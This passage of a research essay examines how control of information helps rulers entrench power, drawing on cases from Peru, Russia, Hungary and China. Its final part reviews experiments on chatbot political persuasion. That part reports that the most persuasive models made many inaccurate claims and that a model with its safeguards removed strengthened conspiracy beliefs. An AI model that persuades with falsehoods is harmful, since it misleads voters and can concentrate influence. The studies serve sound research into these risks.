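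Later events suggest he was roughly right. In September 2000, a small cable channel that he had not bought showed a video of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Other broadcasters picked it up, and Fujimori resigned while in Japan two months later. Many Peruvians had suspected the bribery for years, but now they had all seen the same video. A disputed election and large protests had already weakened the government, though. And when Fujimori openly closed Congress with the army's help in 1992, most Peruvians approved.

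In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared similar places with and without a signal and found that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. In a survey, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after allowing for how they had said they would vote a month earlier.

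These effects are far larger than the near-zero effects of American campaign advertising. The government party was only a few months old, so voters had few settled opinions about it to defend, and NTV was a familiar channel that they watched every day. Its owner had political interests and favoured the government's rivals, so the study measures the effect of coverage that competed with the government's, not of neutral news. NTV's influence did not stop Vladimir Putin from winning the presidency in March 2000, while the channel was still independent. The state-controlled company Gazprom took over the channel a year later, after prosecutors had briefly jailed its owner.

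In all three countries, rulers used power they already had, through the chancellorship, a secret budget or the prosecution service, to gain control of broadcasting. Control of information then helped them keep or extend that power. This fits the moderate view, in which confusion adds to force and money, better than the idea that losing shared understanding concentrates power by itself.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

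Hungary is a harder test because its government controlled most of the media for years but still lost an election. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.45 after 2009. Nord and colleagues rank this as the largest decline of any country still becoming more autocratic in 2025, and have classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010 with 53 percent of the vote. The electoral system turned that into two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party. Much of the press was independent at the time. A recession had discredited the governing Socialists, as had a leaked 2006 recording in which their prime minister admitted lying to the public about the economy. Fidesz therefore won its two-thirds majority, its most important means of entrenching itself, in an election where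 voters were reasonably well informed about the government they were removing.

Fidesz used its majority in Hungary quickly. A 2010 law created a Media Council, Fidesz chose all its members, and the government brought the public broadcasters under a single management. A new constitution and a lower retirement age for judges followed in 2011. Gaining control of the private media took longer and relied mainly on money. Ministries moved state advertising to friendly outlets, which left critical ones short of income, and businessmen close to the party bought newspapers, websites and the second-largest commercial television channel. *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition daily, closed overnight in 2016. In 2018 owners friendly to the government donated more than 400 outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance.

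The Hungarian government banned very little. People who wanted critical news could still find it on several websites and on RTL, the largest commercial channel, which was foreign-owned. But those who relied on a regional newspaper, the public broadcaster and local radio got mostly the government's side.

It is hard to say how much control of the media kept Fidesz in power. In both 2014 and 2018 Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats, the fewest that make a two-thirds majority. If its control of the media was worth even one seat, that control gave it the power to amend the constitution alone. But in 2022 Fidesz beat a united opposition by almost 20 percentage points. That is more than the effect of NTV in Russia, even counting both the votes the government lost and those the opposition gained. A decade of control over the media might have a larger effect than one channel had in one campaign, but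 it would have to be much larger to account for that victory. Electoral rules that favoured the largest party also helped Fidesz, as did the opposition's weaknesses.

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Early reports differed on seat numbers because postal and embassy votes took another week to count. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports a final list vote of 53.18 percent for Tisza, 38.61 percent for Fidesz and 5.63 percent for the far-right party Our Homeland, on a record turnout of nearly 80 percent. Tisza won 141 seats, Fidesz 52 and Our Homeland 6.

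According to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026), Tisza won 96 of the 106 individual constituencies. If the three parties had divided all the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a majority but far short of the 133 it needed to amend the constitution. Rules that had helped Fidesz entrench itself therefore gave Tisza the power to undo Fidesz's work.

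Within days, Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, published an explanation, *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026). It describes Orbán's system as an informational autocracy, which kept power by managing beliefs and constantly demonstrating that it had a majority. Living standards had fallen for most voters since the autumn of 2022, and public services had deteriorated. From the spring of 2024, Magyar gave discontented voters an alternative. He built a movement in the countryside, and his tours of the country to meet voters worked better than the government's media campaign. Investigative journalists also exposed the extent of the government's ties to Russia.

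Political Capital adds that Fidesz and its shrinking base had become trapped in their own information bubble, so the defeat surprised even the party's elite. Forethought had suggested that elites might keep their own view clear while distorting everyone else's. Fidesz seems to have failed to do this, possibly because owning most of the newspapers left it with fewer people willing to tell it that it was unpopular.

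Other accounts of Orbán's defeat emphasise different causes. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) emphasises stagnation, inflation and falling living standards, and says Orbán campaigned on war and sovereignty while voters worried about matters closer to home. *Elections in Hungary*, from the Polish research centre OSW, points to people who had not voted before or had given up on the older opposition parties. According to Szakacs (2026), in *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, Orbán himself said in an interview that media reports about the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed. Defeated leaders have reasons to blame the press, but his remark is still striking because his allies controlled so much of it.

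The vote totals help a little in choosing between these accounts. Fidesz received 3.06 million votes in 2022, its best result ever, and 2.46 million in 2026, so it kept about four fifths of its total. Tisza won 3.39 million, roughly 1.4 million more than the united opposition had won in 2022. Fidesz lost only about 0.6 million votes, so much of the opposition's gain probably came from people who had stayed at home or voted for smaller parties. Friendly media may have helped Fidesz keep its own supporters, but they didn't stop other voters from finding an alternative and turning out for it.

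None of these explanations separates the causes as the German and Russian studies do. People can check shop prices themselves, so a captured newspaper is of limited use in denying inflation, but it may be much more useful in hiding who received a public contract. No one can say whether Fidesz would have lost in 2018 or 2022 if voters had been better informed, or whether it would have kept power in 2026 if it had closed the remaining independent outlets.

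The independent outlets seem to have mattered. In February 2024 the news site 444 revealed that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse at a children's home. The president resigned, and Magyar became famous almost overnight through an interview on a YouTube channel. As in Peru, the government had captured most of the media, but a few outlets could still reach the whole country at once. Hungary's system was less entrenched than it looked, in that citizens could still vote the government out, although they did so only after sixteen years and with the help of a bad economy.

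### Capture by an owner and breakdown without one

In Germany, Peru, Russia and Hungary, a minister, an intelligence chief or a businessman friendly to the ruler decided what a broadcaster would leave out, and the ruler gained from it. These cases support the claim that media capture can help entrench a government, but they are very weak evidence that an unintended decline in shared understanding can do the same.

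There are few clear cases in which an unintended decline in shared understanding led to a lasting concentration of power. Nord and colleagues say that hate speech, disinformation and polarisation fuelled Armenia's recent democratic decline, but Armenia had also lost a war, and its government was restricting free expression at the same time. Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference. Such interference would have been deliberate, and Romania held the election again the following year without any small group taking lasting control.

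Peru since 2021 may be closer. Its democracy has declined without a dominant leader, and it has had seven presidents, only one of whom voters elected directly to the post. Some scholars blame an overbearing legislature. Nord and colleagues don't address whether Peruvians understand events any less well than before. With a new president about once a year, Peru looks more like the weak state that general confusion might produce than like an entrenched one.

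One reason for the shortage of cases may be that confusion rarely concentrates power when nobody directs it. Another is that researchers have mostly measured the conduct of governments and news outlets rather than shared understanding among citizens. V-Dem's media indicators, for example, cover censorship, bias, harassment and the range of views on offer. A country could score well on all of them while its citizens could not agree on whether an election had been fair. Cheap synthetic content and AI systems that filter the news are also too recent to have contributed to most of the 69 declines that Sato and colleagues studied.

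## How much lasting autocracies owe to controlling information

A ruler who has captured the courts and the broadcasters still has to keep power, often through recessions, wars and quarrels among allies. Some autocracies have lasted seventy years, while others have fallen within ten. If the long-lived ones survived mainly by managing what people believed, public confusion can entrench a small group, but it matters much less if they survived because their armies stayed loyal.

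### How an incompetent ruler can pass for a competent one

An informational autocracy keeps power mainly by managing what people believe about the ruler, with little open violence. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models such a regime as a game between a ruler, a small informed elite and the public. The elite knows whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to infer it from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell it. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts.

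Living standards are an unreliable guide to a ruler's competence because they also depend on luck. In a good year, an incompetent ruler can give the public what a competent one could afford in a bad year, and spend the rest on hiding the truth through propaganda, censorship of the elite's messages, or co-optation, which means paying members of the elite to keep quiet. The ruler can also spend money on police to put down a revolt. But unless force is very cheap, rulers in the model use it against the public only when everything else has failed, because using it reveals that they are incompetent.

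In an invented example, the country produces 16 in a good year and 10 in a bad one. An incompetent ruler has a good year, gives the public 10 and keeps 6, which can be spent on propaganda and censorship. Propaganda certain to convince people costs 10, as does blocking every critical message. Spending less on either reduces its chance of success proportionally. The ruler survives only if the propaganda works and no criticism gets through.

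A ruler who relies on censorship does best to spend 3 on propaganda and 3 on censorship. Each then has a 30 percent chance of success, which gives the ruler a 9 percent chance of survival. The price of the elite's silence is harder to work out, because members of the elite would also gain from a better ruler. They charge more when the propaganda is more convincing, because their silence then helps the ruler more. If they charge 2.5 for every 1 spent on propaganda, the ruler spends about 1.7 on propaganda and 4.3 on paying them, and has a 17 percent chance of survival.

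These odds depend on the invented prices, but Guriev and Treisman show that co-optation always gives the ruler better odds when both strategies can be in equilibrium. Some rulers still censor, partly because of what elite groups expect of one another. According to Freedom House, Iran had the world's strictest internet limits in 2013, while Morocco, whose royal family relies on patronage, had some of the lightest.

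The public reasons correctly but can still be wrong about a particular ruler for years. Suppose half of all new rulers are competent, competent ones always stay in office, and incompetent ones have a 50 percent chance of losing office each year. After three years, 89 percent of the rulers still in office are competent. People are then right to trust rulers who have lasted that long, and the incompetent ones who remain also benefit from that trust.

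The model leaves out the difficulty of acting together, so people in it who know the truth revolt. It is therefore an unusually pure version of the claim that a ruler's power can depend on false beliefs.

### Evidence that autocrats use less open violence

If informational autocracies are replacing older dictatorships, autocrats should have become less violent. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) tested this with data on leaders who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years.

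| Share of leaders with | Earlier leaders, by decade they took office | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

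Killings may have fallen more steeply than the records suggest, because human rights groups now monitor governments more closely, which should make recent leaders look worse. The fall is also larger when Guriev and Treisman leave out rulers who faced civil wars.

The theory also predicts that educated people will see through a ruler more often than others do. In Gallup surveys from more than 120 countries, graduates and non-graduates agreed about how free the media were where the press was free. In countries with less press freedom, graduates were less likely than others to say that the media had a lot of freedom, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Graduates were also less likely to approve of their country's leaders in autocracies, but not in established democracies. Both results fit the theory, but 8 points is a small gap if the elite knows the truth and the public doesn't. A university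 degree is only a rough sign of belonging to the elite, so the real gap between the elite and the public may be larger.

A fall in killings doesn't prove that persuasion has replaced fear, because a ruler who terrorises people early on may not need to do so again for years. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge this and average the killings over each ruler's whole time in office, but people may also still be afraid because of what an earlier ruler did. Persuasion may also depend on repression. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which repressing the most sceptical citizens makes it easier to persuade the rest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) concludes from earlier research that authoritarian rule lasts through a combination of subtle manipulation and targeted, pre-emptive repression. Repression of this kind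 could work with only a few dozen arrests, which would hardly affect the figures in the table.

Two of Guriev and Treisman's main examples have since turned to open repression. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to fifteen years for spreading "false information" about its army. Venezuela's government detained about 2,000 people after the disputed presidential election of July 2024. This fits their model, in which rulers use force when other methods fail. But if force can keep a ruler in power after people stop believing him, their false beliefs had mainly made it easier for him to rule, and his survival depended on them less.

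### Control that does not need to persuade anyone

Much of the evidence that people are hard to mislead concerns attempts to change their minds, but governments can also control information without convincing anybody. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening people with punishment for what they publish or read. Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, for example by blocking a foreign website that people can still visit with special software. Flooding means putting out so much other material that unwelcome information is hard to find.

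Roberts argues that the Chinese government aims fear mainly at journalists and activists, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else. Most people are only mildly interested in politics, so a small inconvenience is enough to put them off, and many never notice it. Censorship that people notice can backfire by showing them there is something worth finding. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users installed virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the block. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that these users went on to read blocked Wikipedia pages about politics and follow Chinese activists on Twitter.

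The best evidence on flooding comes from the leaked emails of a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed them in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts written to look as if they came from ordinary citizens, nearly all of them by government employees. From these, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. The writers almost never argued with critics, although many observers had assumed they did. Most posts praised the country, the Communist Party or its heroes, and they came in bursts when protest seemed possible.

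The national figure is extrapolated from a single district, and counting posts doesn't show whether they distracted anyone. But the pattern fits the same three researchers' 2013 finding that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government alone and removed posts that might bring people together. The government seems to worry less about being disliked than about its critics finding one another.

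In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when censorship is easier to get around. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and offered some of them free VPN access. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned a lot about politically sensitive events, came to trust the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed only a little of what they learned on to their roommates.

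Censorship had therefore changed what these students believed, even though most of them showed no interest in escaping it. The experiment supports Roberts's account of friction and counts against the view that information reaches people if they want it, because students didn't know they wanted uncensored information until they had tried it. However, Chen and Yang measured attitudes and plans rather than actions, and students who lose trust in the government may never challenge it.

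### Hidden opposition and sudden revolt

People who know the truth about a ruler may still pretend to support the ruler. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he uses it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they join in. It depends on how much they dislike the government and fear punishment.

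Kuran imagines ten people who will each join a protest once a certain share of the group is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least 20 percent to act. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins, which raises the share to 20 percent and brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold were 30, the protest would stop at two people.

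Before the change, the two groups would look identical to an informer and to their own members. So a ruler can be protected for decades by people hiding their opposition, then lose that protection within days. In a survey a few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, 76 percent of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

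The thresholds also show why information alone can't explain 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. East Germans learned that many others opposed the government, and also that protesting had become safer. By then the Soviet Union had made it fairly clear that its troops would not rescue the government as they had in 1953. If the security forces had killed hundreds of marchers, people would have learned just as much about how many others were unhappy, but many would probably have stayed at home afterwards.

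The economist Chris Edmond shows in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) that noisier information often doesn't make a ruler safer. In his model, a regime falls if enough people attack it, and a stronger regime can withstand more attackers. Each citizen receives an imperfect signal of the regime's strength, and the regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger. Citizens know that it may be exaggerating, but they can't correct for this because a strong regime looks the same as a weaker one that exaggerates.

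Edmond finds that a regime becomes harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough, because the same exaggeration of its strength then reaches almost everyone. With noisier signals, some people would still get the impression that the regime was weak. More sources of information help the opposition if the regime must pay to distort each one, but not if distorting many costs little more than distorting one, much as when friends of the government own hundreds of outlets. By this reasoning, a ruler with a clear message and captured media may be safer than one whose country is full of contradictory rumours. Deliberately controlling information therefore seems much more useful for entrenching a regime than a general decline in understanding.

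### Violent revolutions and loyal armies

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) explain durable autocracy with hardly any reference to what the public believes. They identify 355 autocracies since 1900, 20 of which, including China, Cuba, Iran and the Soviet Union, came out of a social revolution. In a social revolution, a mass movement violently overthrows the old regime, the old state collapses, and the new rulers try to transform society by force.

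About 71 percent of the revolutionary autocracies survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the others. That equals a yearly risk of breakdown of roughly 1 percent for revolutionary regimes and 5 percent for the rest. The underlying statistical study is *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives the average lifespans as nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the rest. The difference remains after allowing for economic growth, oil wealth, level of development and whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman was in charge.

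Revolutionary governments seize property, attack religious institutions and try to spread their revolution abroad, which makes them powerful enemies. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Some of these wars destroyed the new regime, as in Cambodia in 1979. According to Levitsky and Way, the regimes that came through them usually had three advantages:

- The ruling elite closed ranks, because anyone who defected looked like a traitor.
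- The revolutionaries had built their own army and police, whose commanders were often party leaders too.
- War had given them the means and the excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners, churches and other independent centres of power.

Armies could be very loyal to these regimes. Only two of the twenty regimes fell to a military coup. The Soviet army did not challenge Stalin even when he purged 90 percent of its top officers in 1937 and 1938.

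These regimes also survived disasters too obvious for the press to hide. Cuba's economy collapsed after the Soviet Union fell, yet nobody in the Communist Party's leadership defected. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a large enough economic shock exposes an incompetent ruler and brings them down. Several of the best-known informational autocrats held power for fairly short periods by comparison. Fujimori ruled Peru for ten years, Rafael Correa ruled Ecuador for ten and Orbán ruled Hungary for sixteen, although Singapore's governing party has been in power since 1959. Guriev and Treisman expect economic growth to undermine informational autocracies eventually, because it produces more educated people than a ruler can buy or silence.

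This is the best evidence that force and organisation decide how long autocracies last, but it doesn't rule out a large role for information. Most of the twenty regimes censored heavily and ran huge propaganda systems, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from those of a loyal army. Destroying rival organisations such as churches and trade unions is also partly an attack on shared understanding, since they help people coordinate. But destroying them takes force, so a regime must already have power before the resulting confusion can help it keep that power.

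Twenty cases is a small sample, and the political scientist Martin Dimitrov doubts that revolution is what they have in common. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, a review of Levitsky and Way's book, Dimitrov (2023) points out that only six of the twenty regimes developed all three advantages. Five of the six were communist, and many scholars would say that the sixth, Angola, was too. Levitsky and Way also left out thirteen regimes that they considered to be under foreign control. These included six communist governments in Eastern Europe that did not come from revolutions but were very durable, and Dimitrov thinks all but Poland's had the three advantages. Communist rule might therefore explain much of the durability that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution. But the six Eastern European governments all fell within months of one another after Soviet support ended, which suggests that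 they had depended on the Soviet army.

Force also becomes less reliable over time. Levitsky and Way argue that officers who fought in the revolution are willing to fire on crowds, while the professional soldiers who replace them often aren't. Soviet leaders struggled to get their forces to suppress protests in the late 1980s, although the party still controlled an enormous security apparatus. As soldiers become less willing to shoot, soldiers' and protesters' beliefs about one another may matter more.

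### Whether confusion blinds rulers too

China's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, forcing peasants into giant communes and setting impossible production targets. Local officials who reported their harvests honestly risked punishment, so they competed to report enormous ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the true figure was about 200 million. It then demanded grain based on the false reports and kept exporting it while villages starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him, which gave other officials a reason to keep quiet.

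*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths in the countryside and finds that death rates were higher in areas that produced more food per person. The government took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive areas and could not adjust its demands when the actual harvest fell short. The system would have been slow to respond even to accurate reports, so false reports were only part of the problem.

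A ruler's failure to recognize what is happening can be far more dangerous to the public than to the ruler. Mao's government kept power even though the system it had built misled it about basic conditions in the country. Stalin also kept power after ignoring repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941.

In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled, and people began to jeer. He was visibly shocked, and was dead within four days. Ceauşescu had faced what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear rulers, the less they reveal about what they think, and the less rulers know about threats to their rule.

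Gehlbach and colleagues model the dilemma, and a few invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 20 percent of the time, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 77 percent. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 80 percent of the time, cheering raises that chance to only 45 percent. The ruler must then either call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or trust the cheers, which could be fatal.

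The opposition hears the same cheers and is just as unsure what they mean. Gehlbach and colleagues therefore conclude that the dilemma depends largely on the opposition's beliefs as well as the ruler's. A highly repressive ruler loses little by calling out the security forces, and so does it just in case. A moderately repressive one may gamble, as Ceauşescu did. Partly competitive elections can help, because an opposition that sees the ruler win will often decide not to act, even if it suspects some fraud.

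Rulers have other ways to find out what people think. According to the introduction to an interview with him (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2023), Dimitrov argues that communist regimes became good at measuring dissent through the party, the security services and journalists who wrote reports for officials only. Such channels let leaders keep what they learned secret from the public. But they work only if people can safely report bad news through them, and Peng's dismissal shows how easily a leader can destroy that safety.

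Forethought left open whether elites in a world with advanced AI would keep a clear view of events or become as confused as everyone else. They could become confused if their AI systems learned from the same polluted information as the public's. Dimitrov's account of private reporting channels suggests that elites could keep a clear view, but the Great Leap Forward and the defeat that surprised Hungary's ruling party suggest that they might not.

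AI could help rulers learn what is happening in their country by analysing private messages and purchases that no frightened official has edited. It would still depend on such officials for much of its information, including harvest reports. Surveillance also records what people have said and done, but Kuran's thresholds concern what they would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Many East Germans seem not to have known beforehand what they themselves would do.

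Rulers who still had accurate information about their country would be better placed to stop a revolt early. For those who had lost it, the outcome would probably depend on whether their soldiers stayed loyal, at least while they still needed soldiers. China's army stayed loyal to Mao through the famine, but Romania's changed sides the day after Ceauşescu's speech.

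## How far AI can change or confuse political beliefs

Much of the evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from advertisements and social media posts, which, unlike chatbots, cannot answer a voter's objections. Since 2025, researchers have had tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots, and the results are less reassuring than those of earlier research on campaigning.

### What one conversation can do

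In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then talked for about nine minutes on average with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses on 707 issues, using 19 AI models.

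The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The experiments also compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

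| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people fear most, therefore made little difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage in persuasiveness for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. The second finding conflicts with the much larger British experiments.

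Small chatbots can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. This suggests that persuasive AI may not be limited to a few companies or governments, though companies that keep their best training methods secret could still have an advantage.

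Preferences between well-known candidates are harder to move. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Opinion among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved less than 4 points out of 100 towards that candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports a larger shift among Trump voters, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a larger one among Harris voters. Few people changed how they planned to vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

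The same experiment moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. Shifts also reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already, and had much firmer opinions about him than about psychedelics. NTV's large effect on support for Russia's governing party in 1999 fits this pattern, since the party was new.

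### Newer models against advertisements and expert humans

Newer chatbots can be more persuasive than political advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot, compared with 13.5 points after a campaign video. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), had found chatbots about as persuasive as real political advertisements.

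*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

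The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 290 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with those who had received extra coaching. With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is surprising that a single conversation of about 15 minutes with an AI still had any effect months later, but most of the effect does not last until an election the following year.

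### The same method can spread truth or falsehood

The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 British experiments were also among the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

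The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the British and the American experiments, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. However, in the 2026 contests against human experts, participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

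It isn't settled whether chatbots persuade people by giving them facts. In experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, telling a model to use information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. Across all models combined, the instruction made no clear difference.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found none of them false. In a later test that Waldron describes, AI reduced such beliefs even when people thought they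 were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on people treating AI as an authority.

AI can also help people learn about an ordinary vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot based on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot proposals. These voters answered detailed questions about the proposals better than voters who used the guide itself.

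In 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version with its safeguards removed was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the standard version performed much the same. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

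Truth therefore has some advantage, but only if somebody requires the model to stick to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A government that controlled such a company would have a more direct route to influence than buying advertisements.

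### Getting supporters to act

Politicians often gain more from getting people to act than from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

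The models and methods that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An aspiring autocrat with millions of supporters may therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise them than to convert opponents. Signing a petition is easy and safe, though, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI could get people to intimidate election officials or storm a parliament.

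### What separates an experiment from an election

Researchers paid nearly everyone in these experiments to take part. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to find people willing to talk to an AI.

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to chat with a political chatbot by running an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered them a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, less than 1 percent. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

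The 2020 US presidential election shows how close a contest would have to be for these conversations to change the result. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 43,000 votes or so, so Trump would have needed roughly 21,500 Biden voters to switch, in the right places, to win all three. The three states had about 18 million adults. If all of them had seen the advertisement, about 160,000 would have had a conversation. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation has a lasting effect on 5 percent of people, so about 8,000 would have switched their votes. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that changing a vote for president is no harder than changing an opinion on college fees.

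Such campaigns may not be too expensive to run. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video advertising. But the comparison depends mostly on how effective advertisements are in real life, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements are only 1 percent as effective in real life as in a survey, while chatbots are equally effective in both. The median expert they consulted put the figure for advertisements at 14 percent, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter with advertising from $100 to about $7.

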